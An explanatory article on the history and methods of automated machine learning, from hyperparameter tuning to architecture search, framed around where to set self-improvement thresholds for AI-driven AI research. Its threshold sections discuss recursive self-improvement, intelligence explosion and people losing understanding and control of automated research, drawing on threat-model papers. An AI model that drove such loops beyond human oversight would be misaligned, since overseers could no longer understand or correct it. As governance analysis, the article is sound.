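# What decades of AutoML tell us about thresholds for automated AI research

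## What AutoML is, and what a self-improvement threshold is

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that makes design or tuning choices in machine learning that people would otherwise make. Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1970s, though the name dates from about 2013. A self-improvement threshold, a much newer idea, is a stated level of AI-driven AI research at which a company or government requires stronger safeguards. AutoML is already, in a plain sense, AI research done by software, so anyone who writes such a threshold has to decide whether AutoML counts towards it.

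### Training and tuning

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights, usually in many small steps, until the model's outputs match a set of examples as closely as possible. Before training starts, someone has to choose other settings, called hyperparameters, such as the size of each step (the learning rate) or the number of layers in a neural network. *Automated Deep Learning* (Dong, Kedziora and colleagues, 2022) divides these into architecture hyperparameters, which describe the network's structure, and training hyperparameters, which govern how the weights change.

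Suppose a courier firm wants to predict delivery times from distances, using the model "minutes = w × kilometres", which has one weight, w. The firm has two past deliveries to train on: 1 km in 3 minutes and 2 km in 5 minutes. It uses ridge regression, a standard method that picks the w that minimises the sum of the squared errors and a penalty, λw². Here λ is a hyperparameter, and a larger λ pulls w closer to zero. For these two deliveries, w = 13/(5 + λ). The firm also holds back a third delivery, 3 km in 6 minutes, from training. The model's error on such held-back data is its validation error.

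| λ | Weight after training | Squared error, training deliveries | Squared error, held-back delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.60 | 0.20 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 2.17 | 1.14 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 13.00 | 9.00 |

The training error is lowest at λ = 0, as it would be for any data, because the penalty can only pull the weight away from the closest fit. The firm therefore has to choose λ by the error on the held-back delivery, which is lowest at λ = 1.

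*Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018), which also uses ridge regression as an example, gives the two levels names: training minimises an inner objective, and tuning minimises an outer one, the validation error. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, write the same structure for the design of whole networks:

$$\min_{a \in A} L_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

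Here A is the set of candidate designs and L is the loss, which measures error. The search trains each candidate a until its weights w*(a) are as good as they will get, then keeps the candidate with the lowest loss on the validation data. A single held-back delivery is a poor test, since some value of λ will fit it by luck. A common refinement is cross-validation, which splits the data into several parts, holds back each part in turn and averages the errors.

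### Three parts and three families

An AutoML system has a search space, a search method and a way of evaluating candidates. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) organised research on network design under these three headings. The courier firm's search space is the values 0, 1 and 8. Its search method is grid search, which means trying them all. It evaluates each value by training on two deliveries and testing on the third.

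The firm could change any one of these without changing the others. It could widen the space to every λ between 0 and 100, or draw values at random instead of working through a list. If training took weeks rather than microseconds, it could first compare candidates on a smaller problem that takes less compute (a proxy task). But one large group of methods combines searching and evaluating into one process by training a single network whose parts serve as the weights of many candidates.

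People normally choose the search space. White and colleagues give sizes for common architecture search spaces that range from a few thousand candidates to more than 10²⁰. A small space built from hand-picked decisions makes a good design easy to find, but it also makes a truly new one unlikely because the designers have already ruled most new ones out.

Hyperparameter optimisation, the automatic search for good hyperparameter values, is the oldest of the three main families of AutoML. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as a configuration space plus an objective function, as with λ and the validation error above. A typical search covers a few settings that vary independently, such as learning rate and batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each change to its weights).

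Architecture search chooses the network's structure. For the courier firm, the software would replace "w × kilometres" with several layers of calculation and decide how to connect them. The candidates are graphs of operations rather than lists of numbers. Some researchers class architecture search as a kind of hyperparameter optimisation, though in practice the techniques often differ a good deal.

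The third family replaces the training rule. Ordinary training uses a hand-written rule that works out which change in w would reduce the error, then moves w a little that way. A learned optimiser is an update rule that is itself produced by training, often a small neural network with its own weights. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) treats the search for such a rule as related to hyperparameter optimisation, except that there are usually far more numbers to find and the score is often an average over a range of tasks, rather than the courier firm's single task.

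All three families start from a problem a person has already posed. Dong and colleagues mapped automation across the whole deep-learning workflow in 2022 and marked automated problem formulation as unexplored.

### From algorithm selection to research agents

*A literature review on automated machine learning* (Alcobaça and de Carvalho, 2025) traces the field back to the computer scientist John Rice. Most of the early dates below come from that review.

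- **1976.** Rice publishes the algorithm-selection problem: given a new problem, which algorithm is likely to perform best on it? Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, had first set it out in a Purdue University technical report.
- **Late 1980s.** The first architecture searches appear, to little notice outside the field.
- **1991.** F. E. Ritter tunes a neural network with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates candidate settings. The result beats both the developer's default values and a specialist's hand tuning.
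- **1995.** Kohavi and John state hyperparameter optimisation as a formal problem and build a program that tunes a given learning algorithm by cross-validation.
- **2013.** Auto-WEKA searches over learning algorithms and their hyperparameters together. The term AutoML appears to date from this work.
- **2016.** Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, at Google, use reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to design networks, and architecture search becomes a popular subject.
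- **2017.** Google announces its AutoML project.
- **April 2026.** Anthropic publishes an experiment in which agents running on its Claude models work on an open problem in AI safety. As Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes it, the agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.
- **November 2026.** *NeoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent that develops models for time series, meaning data recorded over time.

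A research agent is a language model that proposes, codes, runs and interprets machine-learning experiments in a loop. *NeoResearch* has two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop holds the design fixed and adjusts settings such as learning rate and batch size, while the outer loop handles changes to the architecture or data preparation. The system finally selects the candidate with the lowest validation error. The inner loop is therefore familiar hyperparameter optimisation, with a language model in place of the older search method. Programs often combine old and new automation in this way, which makes the two harder to separate.

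### How Google's AutoML looked in 2017

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented AutoML at the company's developer conference in May 2017. Le and Zoph (2017) explained how it worked in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*. A "controller" network proposes a "child" network. The system trains the child, measures its accuracy on held-out data and feeds the score back to the controller, which gradually shifts its proposals towards designs that score well. The cycle repeats thousands of times. They estimated that a typical ten-layer network has about 10¹⁰ possible designs. They reported that AutoML's designs were as accurate as the best designs by human experts on two standard tests, recognising small images and predicting the next word of a text.

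The press presented this as AI starting to build AI. In MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence*, Pichai said the project "could accelerate the whole field". The article described machine-learning software taking over part of the work of creating such software, and pointed readers to a related piece headed "AI Software Learns to Make AI Software". Le and Zoph laughed when the reporter asked whether they were on track to put themselves out of a job. The method still needed too much computing power for wide use, having occupied 800 graphics processors for several weeks. In its review of the year, Google (2018) grouped architecture search with learned optimisation algorithms and called the automation of machine learning "a fundamental capability" that truly intelligent systems would need.

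Much of that vocabulary has returned in the current debate about AI research agents, but the system was much narrower than the vocabulary implies. Feedback improved the controller's proposals only within a space that people had defined. The child networks recognised images or predicted words, and had no part in designing their successors.

People also extended the method. Later in 2017 the team wanted to apply the search to ImageNet, a far larger collection of images, but doing so directly would have taken many months. According to Google's *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection*, the researchers redesigned the search space so that the software only had to find a good layer, which they could then stack many times. They ran the search on the small images and used the best layers for ImageNet.

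### What a threshold has to tell apart

The case for a self-improvement threshold rests on two concerns, both described in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop. As AI does more of the research, people understand and control less of it. If progress speeds up, they also have less time to notice dangerous capabilities and respond. A threshold fixes in advance the point at which these concerns call for stronger safeguards.

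The threshold is hard to place. One that a tuning run from 2017 would cross is useless, because every serious developer crossed it years ago. Even a criterion that sounds demanding, such as "software outperforms a specialist at a research task", can be too low, since Ritter's program met that one in 1991. The opposite mistake is to treat each new task that AI takes over as one more kind of tuning, in which case the threshold may never apply to anything. Some observers compare AI's present role in research to spreadsheets replacing paper, while others see the first stage of a feedback loop. Toner and colleagues found that both camps held assumptions that let them explain away contrary evidence. In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology announced an $875,000 project on governing self-improving systems, which aims in part to identify "actionable risk thresholds" (*IST Launches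 Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing automation, acceleration and recursion. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the extent of automation separately from the rate of AI progress, and treat a recursive feedback loop as one way automation might speed up that progress.

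*AutoML to Date and Beyond* (2021) sorts AutoML systems into levels by how much of the process they automate. For AI research as a whole, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At level 3 AI "collaborates" under close direction, and at level 4 it "leads" while a person supervises. By Anthropic's own figures on this scale for August 2026, cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work and at least collaborated on more than 90%. The breadth of automation matters as well as its level, because a grid search left running overnight would arguably earn a 4 or a 5 too, but on only one of the more than sixty tasks.

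Acceleration is the rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. It can happen without any automation, for instance because companies buy more chips. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why automation can also bring very little acceleration. If AI takes over a fraction p of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s). With half the work automated at ten times the speed, that factor is about 1.8, and even with infinitely fast AI it could not exceed 2. The formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same, which may be wrong. Some participants in the workshop expected human researchers to keep finding new kinds of work that AI could not yet do.

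Recursion is a loop in which an improved AI system is better at producing the next improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good described its extreme form, an "intelligence explosion", in the 1960s. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) locates the loop in whole research organisations, with people, AI agents and computers all taking part, so it need not consist of one program rewriting its own code. The paper adds that a growing role for AI does not by itself show that such a loop exists.

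A self-improvement loop does not always grow without limit. Suppose an advance of size 1 makes AI better at research, which leads to a further advance of size r, then one of size r², and so on. If r is 0.5, the process dies out and the advances add up to 2, but if r is 1 or more, their total grows without limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) develops a fuller model along these lines, in which the tipping point depends on whether the gains from better AI outpace the growing difficulty of research, rather than on a particular level of intelligence.

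On this definition, a weak loop could exist well before anything dramatic happens, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) judges that loops that still include people are "arguably already at play". Many writers reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for something stronger, and usage varies even within one company. Anthropic defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet." In 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the term for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which he wrote "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic".

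## Hyperparameter optimisation compared with random search

Random search, which tries settings drawn at random, is about the simplest form of automated tuning, and it works surprisingly well. Researchers therefore use it as a baseline for more sophisticated methods, giving both the same search space and the same compute. The best methods need far fewer trials than random search, but the finished model is often only slightly better.

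### Why random draws beat a grid

The courier firm had one setting to tune and could try every value on its list. With more settings, a grid has to include every combination, so three values for each of seven settings mean 3⁷ = 2,187 training runs. Most of those runs are wasted if only a few settings affect the result. If there are two settings and only the learning rate matters, a 3 × 3 grid uses nine runs to try three learning rates, while nine random draws try nine. The gap widens as settings are added. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of 60 runs over six settings, where a grid can try only about two values of each (60^(1/6) ≈ 2) and random search tries 60.

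*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) compared random search with grid search on small neural networks that other researchers had already tuned by grid search, for image tasks such as reading rotated handwritten digits. Eight random trials matched or beat grids averaging 100 trials. Only one to four of the seven settings mattered much on any one data set. The learning rate always did, but the others varied between data sets, so nobody could have built an efficient grid in advance. Random search did less well against experts who had combined hand adjustment with grids to tune a more complicated type of network with 32 settings. It tied with them on four of seven data sets and won on one.

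A short calculation shows why a modest number of draws is often enough. The chance that one draw misses the best 5% of the space is 0.95, so the chance that 60 independent draws all miss it is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.05. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

The formula does not include the number of settings. But a candidate in the best 5% may still score well below the best one, and reaching the top 1% with the same confidence takes 299 draws. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) adds that the good region usually shrinks exponentially as the number of important settings grows. If good values fill half the range of each important setting, finding a good combination at that confidence takes 95 draws with five such settings and more than 3,000 with ten. Even so, random search later proved a strong baseline for architecture search too.

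### Bayesian optimisation, TPE and CMA-ES

Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one, whereas random search ignores them. It relies on a surrogate model, a statistical model that is quick to evaluate and predicts how well untried settings would score. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which attaches an uncertainty to every prediction. This uncertainty is small near settings already tried and large far from them.

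1. Train the real model with a few settings, often random ones, and record the scores.
2. Fit the surrogate to all the scores so far.
3. Find the settings with the highest expected improvement according to the surrogate.
4. Train the real model with those settings, record the score and go back to step 2, until the compute runs out.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*, write expected improvement as

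$$EI(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_f\left[\max\{f(\theta) - f^*, 0\}\right]$$

Here θ is a set of hyperparameter values, f(θ) is its unknown score and f\* is a target, usually the best score so far. The average is over the surrogate's probability distribution for f. A trial that falls short of the target counts as zero rather than a loss, because the earlier best is still available.

Suppose the best accuracy so far is 90%. The surrogate predicts with near certainty that one candidate, close to earlier trials, will reach 91%, an expected improvement of 1 point. It gives another candidate, in an unexplored region, equal chances of reaching 84% or 94%. The second candidate's average is only 89%, but its expected improvement is 2 points (half of 0 plus half of 4), so the program tries it first.

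The method suits problems with a handful of settings and a score that varies smoothly. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2026), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, a talk looking back on a decade of this work, say it can comfortably handle up to about five settings. They add that the first 10 to 20 trials are close to random because the surrogate has too little data.

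Two other methods are still standard comparisons, including in tests of language models as tuners. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011) introduced the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), a variant of Bayesian optimisation. TPE divides past trials into a good group and the rest, estimates how common each value is in both groups, and proposes values that are common among the good trials and rare among the others. Its tree structure lets it handle settings that exist only when another setting has a certain value, such as the width of a third layer.

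CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them, and moves the centre of the distribution towards the better ones, without using a surrogate. It also stretches and tilts the distribution along directions that have produced better candidates, which helps when two settings have to change together. Because it works on numbers, it is poorly suited to choices between named options.

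### Successive halving and Hyperband

Another way to save compute is to stop bad runs early. Successive halving trains many random configurations briefly, discards the worst and trains the rest further. The version below, from *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016), keeps the best third in each round rather than the best half. One unit of training is one pass through the data.

| Round | Configurations | Units of training each | Cost of the round |
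|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 units, the same as training five configurations in full. Training all 81 in full would take 81 × 81 = 6,561 units, about sixteen times as much. The saving depends on early results predicting later ones. A configuration that starts slowly but finishes well, as one with a low learning rate may, can be eliminated in the first round.

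Nobody knows beforehand how early it is safe to cut configurations, so Hyperband runs several schedules that make their first cut at different points. The most aggressive is the one in the table, and the most cautious trains five random configurations to the end, which is plain random search. On three image-recognition data sets, Li and colleagues found Hyperband more than 20 times as fast as random search. In most of their experiments, the most aggressive schedule alone would have done better than Hyperband. Later programs combine early stopping with a TPE-style choice of candidates. Jamieson had resisted the combination because he doubted Bayesian optimisation, but concedes that it works very well in practice.

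### Two conflicting comparisons

Li and colleagues also compared the methods on 117 data sets, giving each method an hour per data set. The search space had 110 hyperparameters, covering 15 kinds of classifier and many ways to prepare the data. With equal budgets, TPE and another Bayesian method, SMAC, ranked above both random search and Hyperband, but random search with double the budget ranked above all of them. Judged by average rank, doubling the compute for random search therefore helped more than switching to a Bayesian method. On nearly every data set, each method's test error was within half a percentage point of random search's. Ahmed, Shahriari and Schmidt (2016), in *Do we need "Harmless" Bayesian Optimization and "First-Order" Bayesian Optimization?*, called the finding "shocking" and noted that other studies had reported large gains.

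A 2020 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS produced a very different result. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner et al., 2021) reports that 61 of the 65 teams beat random search at tuning standard machine-learning models. The winning program did as well in 128 trials as random search would in 15,512, or 121 times as many. To match TPE and CMA-ES at their default settings, random search would need 3.7 and 1.7 times as many trials, respectively. The organisers supplied the search spaces, so the teams competed only on the search method.

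The results conflict less than they appear to. A default TPE reduced the number of trials needed by a small factor in the competition and by less than a factor of two on the 117 data sets, where the search space was much larger. The 121-fold figure came from a program that its team had built for this kind of task, and it measures the saving in trials, not the gain in quality. On average, the best of 128 random draws lies in the top 0.8% of a space and the best of 15,512 in the top 0.006%. Reaching the top 0.006% with 128 trials is impressive, but it improves the finished model only if scores are still rising that close to the top. On the 117 data sets, scores had mostly levelled off.

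### Tuning AlphaGo

AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's AI company DeepMind, shows that tuning can improve a leading system. Chen and colleagues first tried adjusting its game-playing settings one at a time. Testing each value took 1,000 games and 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors, so testing five values for each of six settings would have taken more than eight days. They switched to Bayesian optimisation and played only 50 games for each candidate. A win rate measured over 50 games can easily be off by 7 percentage points, so they gave the surrogate an estimate of that noise along with each score.

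Before AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, tuning raised its win rate in self-play to 66.5%, from the 50% expected against an identical copy, and the tuned version played the match. According to the detailed results, the 66.5% is for a formula that divides thinking time among the moves, tested against a fixed 30 seconds a move. In two earlier rounds of development, tuning the settings of its look-ahead search gave win rates of 63.2% and 64.4%. The best values were far from those people had found by hand, and because the settings interacted, people could not always have reached them by changing one or two at a time.

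The improvements in win rate are relative to hand-tuned or default settings. They show that tuning was valuable, but Chen and colleagues did not run random search for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the improvement required Bayesian optimisation.

Some of the gains also fed into later versions. The team tuned fast players that generated games for training AlphaGo's neural networks, and improved four key versions by the equivalent of a roughly 68% to 85% win rate against the untuned players. Better players produced better training data. This is a weak feedback loop of the kind described earlier, but it depended on people, who chose 3 to 10 settings for each task, wrote the formulas that contained them and applied the lessons to the next design. In one case, tuning gave more and more weight to a neural network's evaluation of a position over quick simulated games, and the team eventually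 dropped the simulations.

### Settings for very large models

A developer that can afford only one full training run of a large language model cannot try even two configurations at that size, let alone 60. As *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes, the cost rules out traditional search, so developers tune small models and use the same settings for the large one. Jamieson and Talwalkar relay an informal account in which developers train several small models, make the best ones bigger and train them on more data, then repeat. This resembles successive halving, though Jamieson and Talwalkar do not claim that their work influenced the practice.

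But the best settings change with a model's size. A wider layer adds up more terms, so a learning rate that suits a narrow network can push a wide one too far at each step. In one experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate shifted roughly tenfold as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. The paper's remedy, µTransfer, rescales the initial weights and the learning rates according to width, so that each step changes every layer by a similar amount at any size. The best learning rate then stays nearly constant, and developers can copy it from a small model. Using settings from a model of 40 million weights, the researchers beat the published results of a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3. The tuning used 7% of the compute of one full training run. Settings that guard against overfitting, such as the courier firm's λ, do not transfer this way.

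The alternative is to fit a formula. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, tried seven learning rates on models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion weights, and fitted

$$\text{best learning rate} \propto N^{-0.22} D^{-0.35}$$

where N is the size of the model and D the amount of training data. Doubling the model thus lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%. On models of 4 and 12 billion weights, the formula gave better results than µTransfer. After a final stage of training, the 4-billion-weight model scored 43.5% on a broad English knowledge test, against 42.2% with µTransfer.

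Researchers still disagree about why transfer works. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, trace nearly all of µTransfer's advantage to a higher learning rate in the layer that turns pieces of text into numbers. Zhou and colleagues gained almost nothing by tuning that layer separately, and suspect that newer architectures are less sensitive to such choices. The transfer rules also have to be derived again when the architecture changes, as Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *GQA-μP* for a now common way of saving memory.

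At every scale, people decide what the software may vary, and the best setting they allow limits the gain. The AlphaGo team got past one such limit by replacing a fixed number with a formula that changed during the game, which gave the software new settings to tune. Tuning reliably improves on default settings, but a 121-fold reduction in trials is weak evidence of how much better the resulting model will be. The winner of a 2020 tuning competition could therefore have met a self-improvement threshold defined by speed-up on a single research task.

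## Architecture search: methods, reported gains and compute costs

Between 2016 and 2018, architecture search produced image classifiers slightly more accurate than the best hand-designed ones. Over the same period, the compute needed for one search fell from about 22,400 GPU-days to less than one (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day).

Most of the results below are error rates on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. Researchers train on 50,000 of them, holding some back for validation during the search, and test on the other 10,000, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points is ten test photographs. The networks are convolutional, meaning each layer slides small filters across the image to pick out patterns.

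### A controller trained by reinforcement learning

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) describes in detail the controller method that Google presented to the public the following year. The controller is a small recurrent network that makes choices one at a time and feeds each choice into the next. For every layer, it picks a filter height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each) and a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64), which gives 64 combinations per layer before it picks which earlier layers feed into the new one.

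1. The controller assigns probabilities to the options for each choice and draws from them, until it has described a complete child network.
2. A processor trains the child from random weights for 50 passes through 45,000 images.
3. The system measures the child's accuracy on 5,000 held-back images. The reward is the cube of the best accuracy in the last five passes, which widens the gaps between good children: accuracies of 0.90 and 0.93 become rewards of 0.73 and 0.80.
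4. The system adjusts the controller's weights so that choices which led to high rewards become more likely.

Step 4 can't use ordinary training, because there is no formula for how a child's accuracy responds to a small change in the controller's weights. Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, a standard rule that needs only the rewards:

$$\nabla_{\theta} J \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t \mid a_{t-1},\dots,a_1;\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

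Here θ is the controller's weights, J is its expected reward, m is the number of children in a batch and T is the number of choices that describe a child. The t-th choice is a_t, the k-th child's reward is R_k, and b is a running average of earlier results. If a child's reward exceeds b, the update raises the probability of every choice that went into that child, including any bad ones. Good choices become more probable than bad ones only over many children, which is one reason the method needs so many.

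The system trained 800 child networks at a time and 12,800 in all. Zoph and Le then took the best one, ran a small grid search over its learning rate and three other settings, and trained it to convergence. Its test error was 4.47%, which they reduced to 3.65% by manually adding 40 filters to every layer. The closest hand-designed rival, a version of the DenseNet network, had an error of 3.74%, and a more compact version of DenseNet had already reached 3.46%. The reported gain over the closest rival was therefore nine test photographs, and it depended on the filters added after the search.

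The search did find useful structure. One of its smaller networks, with 15 layers, had an error rate of 5.50%, which rose to 7.97% when Zoph and Le removed the connections that skip layers. The gain on text was larger. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, the best published perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) fell from 66.0 to 62.4.

### Searching for a cell instead of a network

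The follow-up, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017), introduced the redesign for ImageNet mentioned earlier. The controller designs two small modules, or cells, one that keeps the image size and one that halves it, and people stack copies of them to build networks called NASNets. Each cell has five blocks. For each block the controller makes five choices: two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way to combine the results. The whole search therefore covers 50 choices.

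People decided the rest, including the number of cells and filters and the list of 13 operations, which they compiled from those common in published networks. They also reduced the compute needed to test each of the 20,000 candidates by using small stacks and training them for only 20 passes, on CIFAR-10 rather than ImageNet. Afterwards they trained the best 250 to convergence and chose the best of those.

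A large NASNet reached an error of 2.40% on CIFAR-10. The best earlier result was 2.56%, from a hand-designed network of similar size. On ImageNet, the NASNet's accuracy was 82.7%, 1.2 percentage points above the best published hand-designed network, and it needed 28% less computation. An unpublished hand-designed network had also reached 82.7% but needed nearly twice as much computation as the NASNet.

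### Evolution

In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) searched the NASNet space with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no controller. Their program starts with a population of 100 random architectures and trains and scores each one. It then draws 25 at random, copies the most accurate of them and makes one small random change to the copy, either swapping an operation or rewiring an input. It trains and scores the new architecture, adds it to the population and deletes the oldest member. The program repeats this cycle until it has trained 20,000 models.

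Most earlier programs deleted the worst member of the population instead of the oldest. Deleting the oldest helps because training is noisy, and a mediocre architecture sometimes scores well by luck. If the program deletes only the worst member, a lucky model can stay in the population for the whole run and leave many descendants. Deleting the oldest removes every model soon, so an architecture survives only if its copies keep scoring well each time the program retrains them. Real and colleagues compared the two rules on a toy problem whose only difficulty was noise, and the advantage of deleting the oldest grew as the problem got harder.

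They also ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, with the same search space and training code. Evolution improved fastest at the start. Reinforcement learning had caught up in accuracy by 20,000 models, though its networks needed more calculation, and random search finished behind both. Since evolution is, in their words, "random search plus selection", the more elaborate learning by the reinforcement learning controller seems to have added little to the final accuracy.

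The winner, AmoebaNet-A, had a CIFAR-10 error of 3.34%, against 3.41% for a NASNet of about the same size. On ImageNet, it reached 82.8% accuracy with about 87 million weights, level with NASNet. It set a record of 83.9% only after the researchers enlarged it to 469 million weights.

In a later variant, people continued the evolution by hand. They looked at which changes were still helping late in a run, made more changes of the same kind and adjusted the training for speed. The resulting network won a Stanford competition for the lowest ImageNet training cost, at $49.30.

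### Sharing weights between candidates

Both methods train each candidate from scratch, record one number and throw the weights away. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, identified this as the main reason the search takes so much compute. Their method, ENAS, keeps the weights in one large network that contains every candidate. If a candidate uses a 3 × 3 filter in layer 2, training it updates the weights stored for that filter in that layer, and the next candidate with the same filter there starts from those weights. One of their search spaces has 12 layers with six possible operations each, so ENAS stores weights for only 72 operations. With the possible connections between layers, these operations can form about 1.6 × 10²⁹ different networks.

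ENAS alternates between training the shared weights and training the controller, keeping one fixed while it trains the other. It trains the weights for one full pass through the data, drawing a new candidate architecture at each step. It then trains the controller for 2,000 steps, using accuracy on a small batch of validation images as the reward. At the end, ENAS draws several candidates, scores each on a single batch and retrains only the best one from scratch.

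The cell search took about half a day on one GPU and produced a network with a 3.54% error, close to NASNet's 3.41%. Pham and colleagues attribute the gap to skipping NASNet's final step of training many finalists and keeping the best.

Sharing weights saves compute but makes each candidate's score less accurate, because the same weights have to serve many candidates at once. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) notes that no single architecture can reach its best performance this way, and cites evidence that the architectures chosen by such searches do about as well as randomly chosen ones. Pham and colleagues had compared ENAS with only one random pair of cells, which had an error of 6.77%.

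### Gradient search over a relaxed space

The number of possible networks grows exponentially with depth and width, as *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) notes, and methods that test candidates one by one can sample only a tiny share. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, turned the choice between candidates into numbers that can change gradually. Each connection in a DARTS cell carries a blend of all the candidate operations at once:

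$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o\in O}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'\in O}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\,o(x)$$

Here x is the input to the connection, O is the set of candidate operations (one of which is "no connection") and α_o is the score for operation o. The fraction turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. With three operations scored 2, 1 and 0, the shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. All scores start at zero, so every operation begins with an equal share. When the search ends, the program keeps the operation with the largest share on each connection and the two strongest inputs to each point in the cell.

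Because the shares vary smoothly, the program can work out which small change in the scores would reduce the validation error, much as ordinary training does for weights. The objective is the two-level one given earlier for architecture search, with the scores α in place of a whole design:

$$\min_{\alpha} L_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha)$$

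Finding w\*(α) exactly would mean training the whole network again after every change to α. DARTS takes a single training step of size ξ instead and treats the result as if it were w\*(α). It adjusts the scores along

$$\nabla_{\alpha} L_{\text{val}}\big(w-\xi\nabla_{w}L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha),\,\alpha\big)$$

then takes an ordinary training step on the weights, and repeats.

A toy problem in the paper shows the purpose of the look-ahead step. The training loss is (w − α)² and the validation loss is αw − 2α + 1. Training pulls w to α, where the validation loss becomes α² − 2α + 1 = (α − 1)², which is lowest at α = 1. Without the look-ahead (ξ = 0), the program treats w as fixed whenever it adjusts α. The slope of the validation loss with respect to α is then w − 2, so the search settles where w and α both equal 2 and the loss is 1 instead of 0. With ξ = 0.5, the look-ahead step moves w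 exactly to α, and the search settles at α = 1. Liu and colleagues knew of no guarantee that DARTS converges for real networks, but on CIFAR-10 the look-ahead reduced the error from 3.00% to 2.76%.

The validation data are as necessary here as they were for the courier firm, whose training error was always lowest at λ = 0. When Liu and colleagues fitted scores and weights together on all the data, the error rose to 3.56% with one procedure and 4.16% with another. Both are worse than the 3.29% from their random-search baseline, which trained 24 random cells briefly and kept the best.

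### Error rates and compute side by side

The last column is for networks trained with cutout, a trick that blanks out part of each training image and usually lowers the error.

| Search | Processors × days | GPU-days | Test error | Test error with cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First controller search (2016) | 800 × 28 | 22,400 | 4.47% | not given |
| NASNet-A (2017) | 450 × 4 | 1,800 | 3.41% | 2.65% |
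| AmoebaNet-A (2018) | 450 × 7 | 3,150 | 3.34% | 3.12% |
| ENAS (2018) | 1 × 0.45 | 0.45 | 3.54% | 2.89% |
| DARTS (2018) | 1 × 1, four runs | 4 | not given | 2.76% |

The compute figures are uncertain. The 28-day figure comes from Zoph and colleagues. For the same search, Pham and colleagues give 21 to 28 days, and White and colleagues give two weeks, which would halve the total. Zoph and colleagues also mislabeled their units: they multiplied processors by days to get 22,400 and 2,000 but called both results GPU-hours. The totals in GPU-hours are 24 times as large.

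The NASNet paper's figure of 2,000 GPU-days is based on 500 processors, the number in its main text, but its appendix gives 450. Later papers copied one version or the other. Liu and colleagues list 2,000 GPU-days for NASNet, while *SNAS* (2018), another paper on gradient-based search, lists 1,800. Pham and colleagues used the correct units, giving 32,400 to 43,200 GPU-hours for three to four days.

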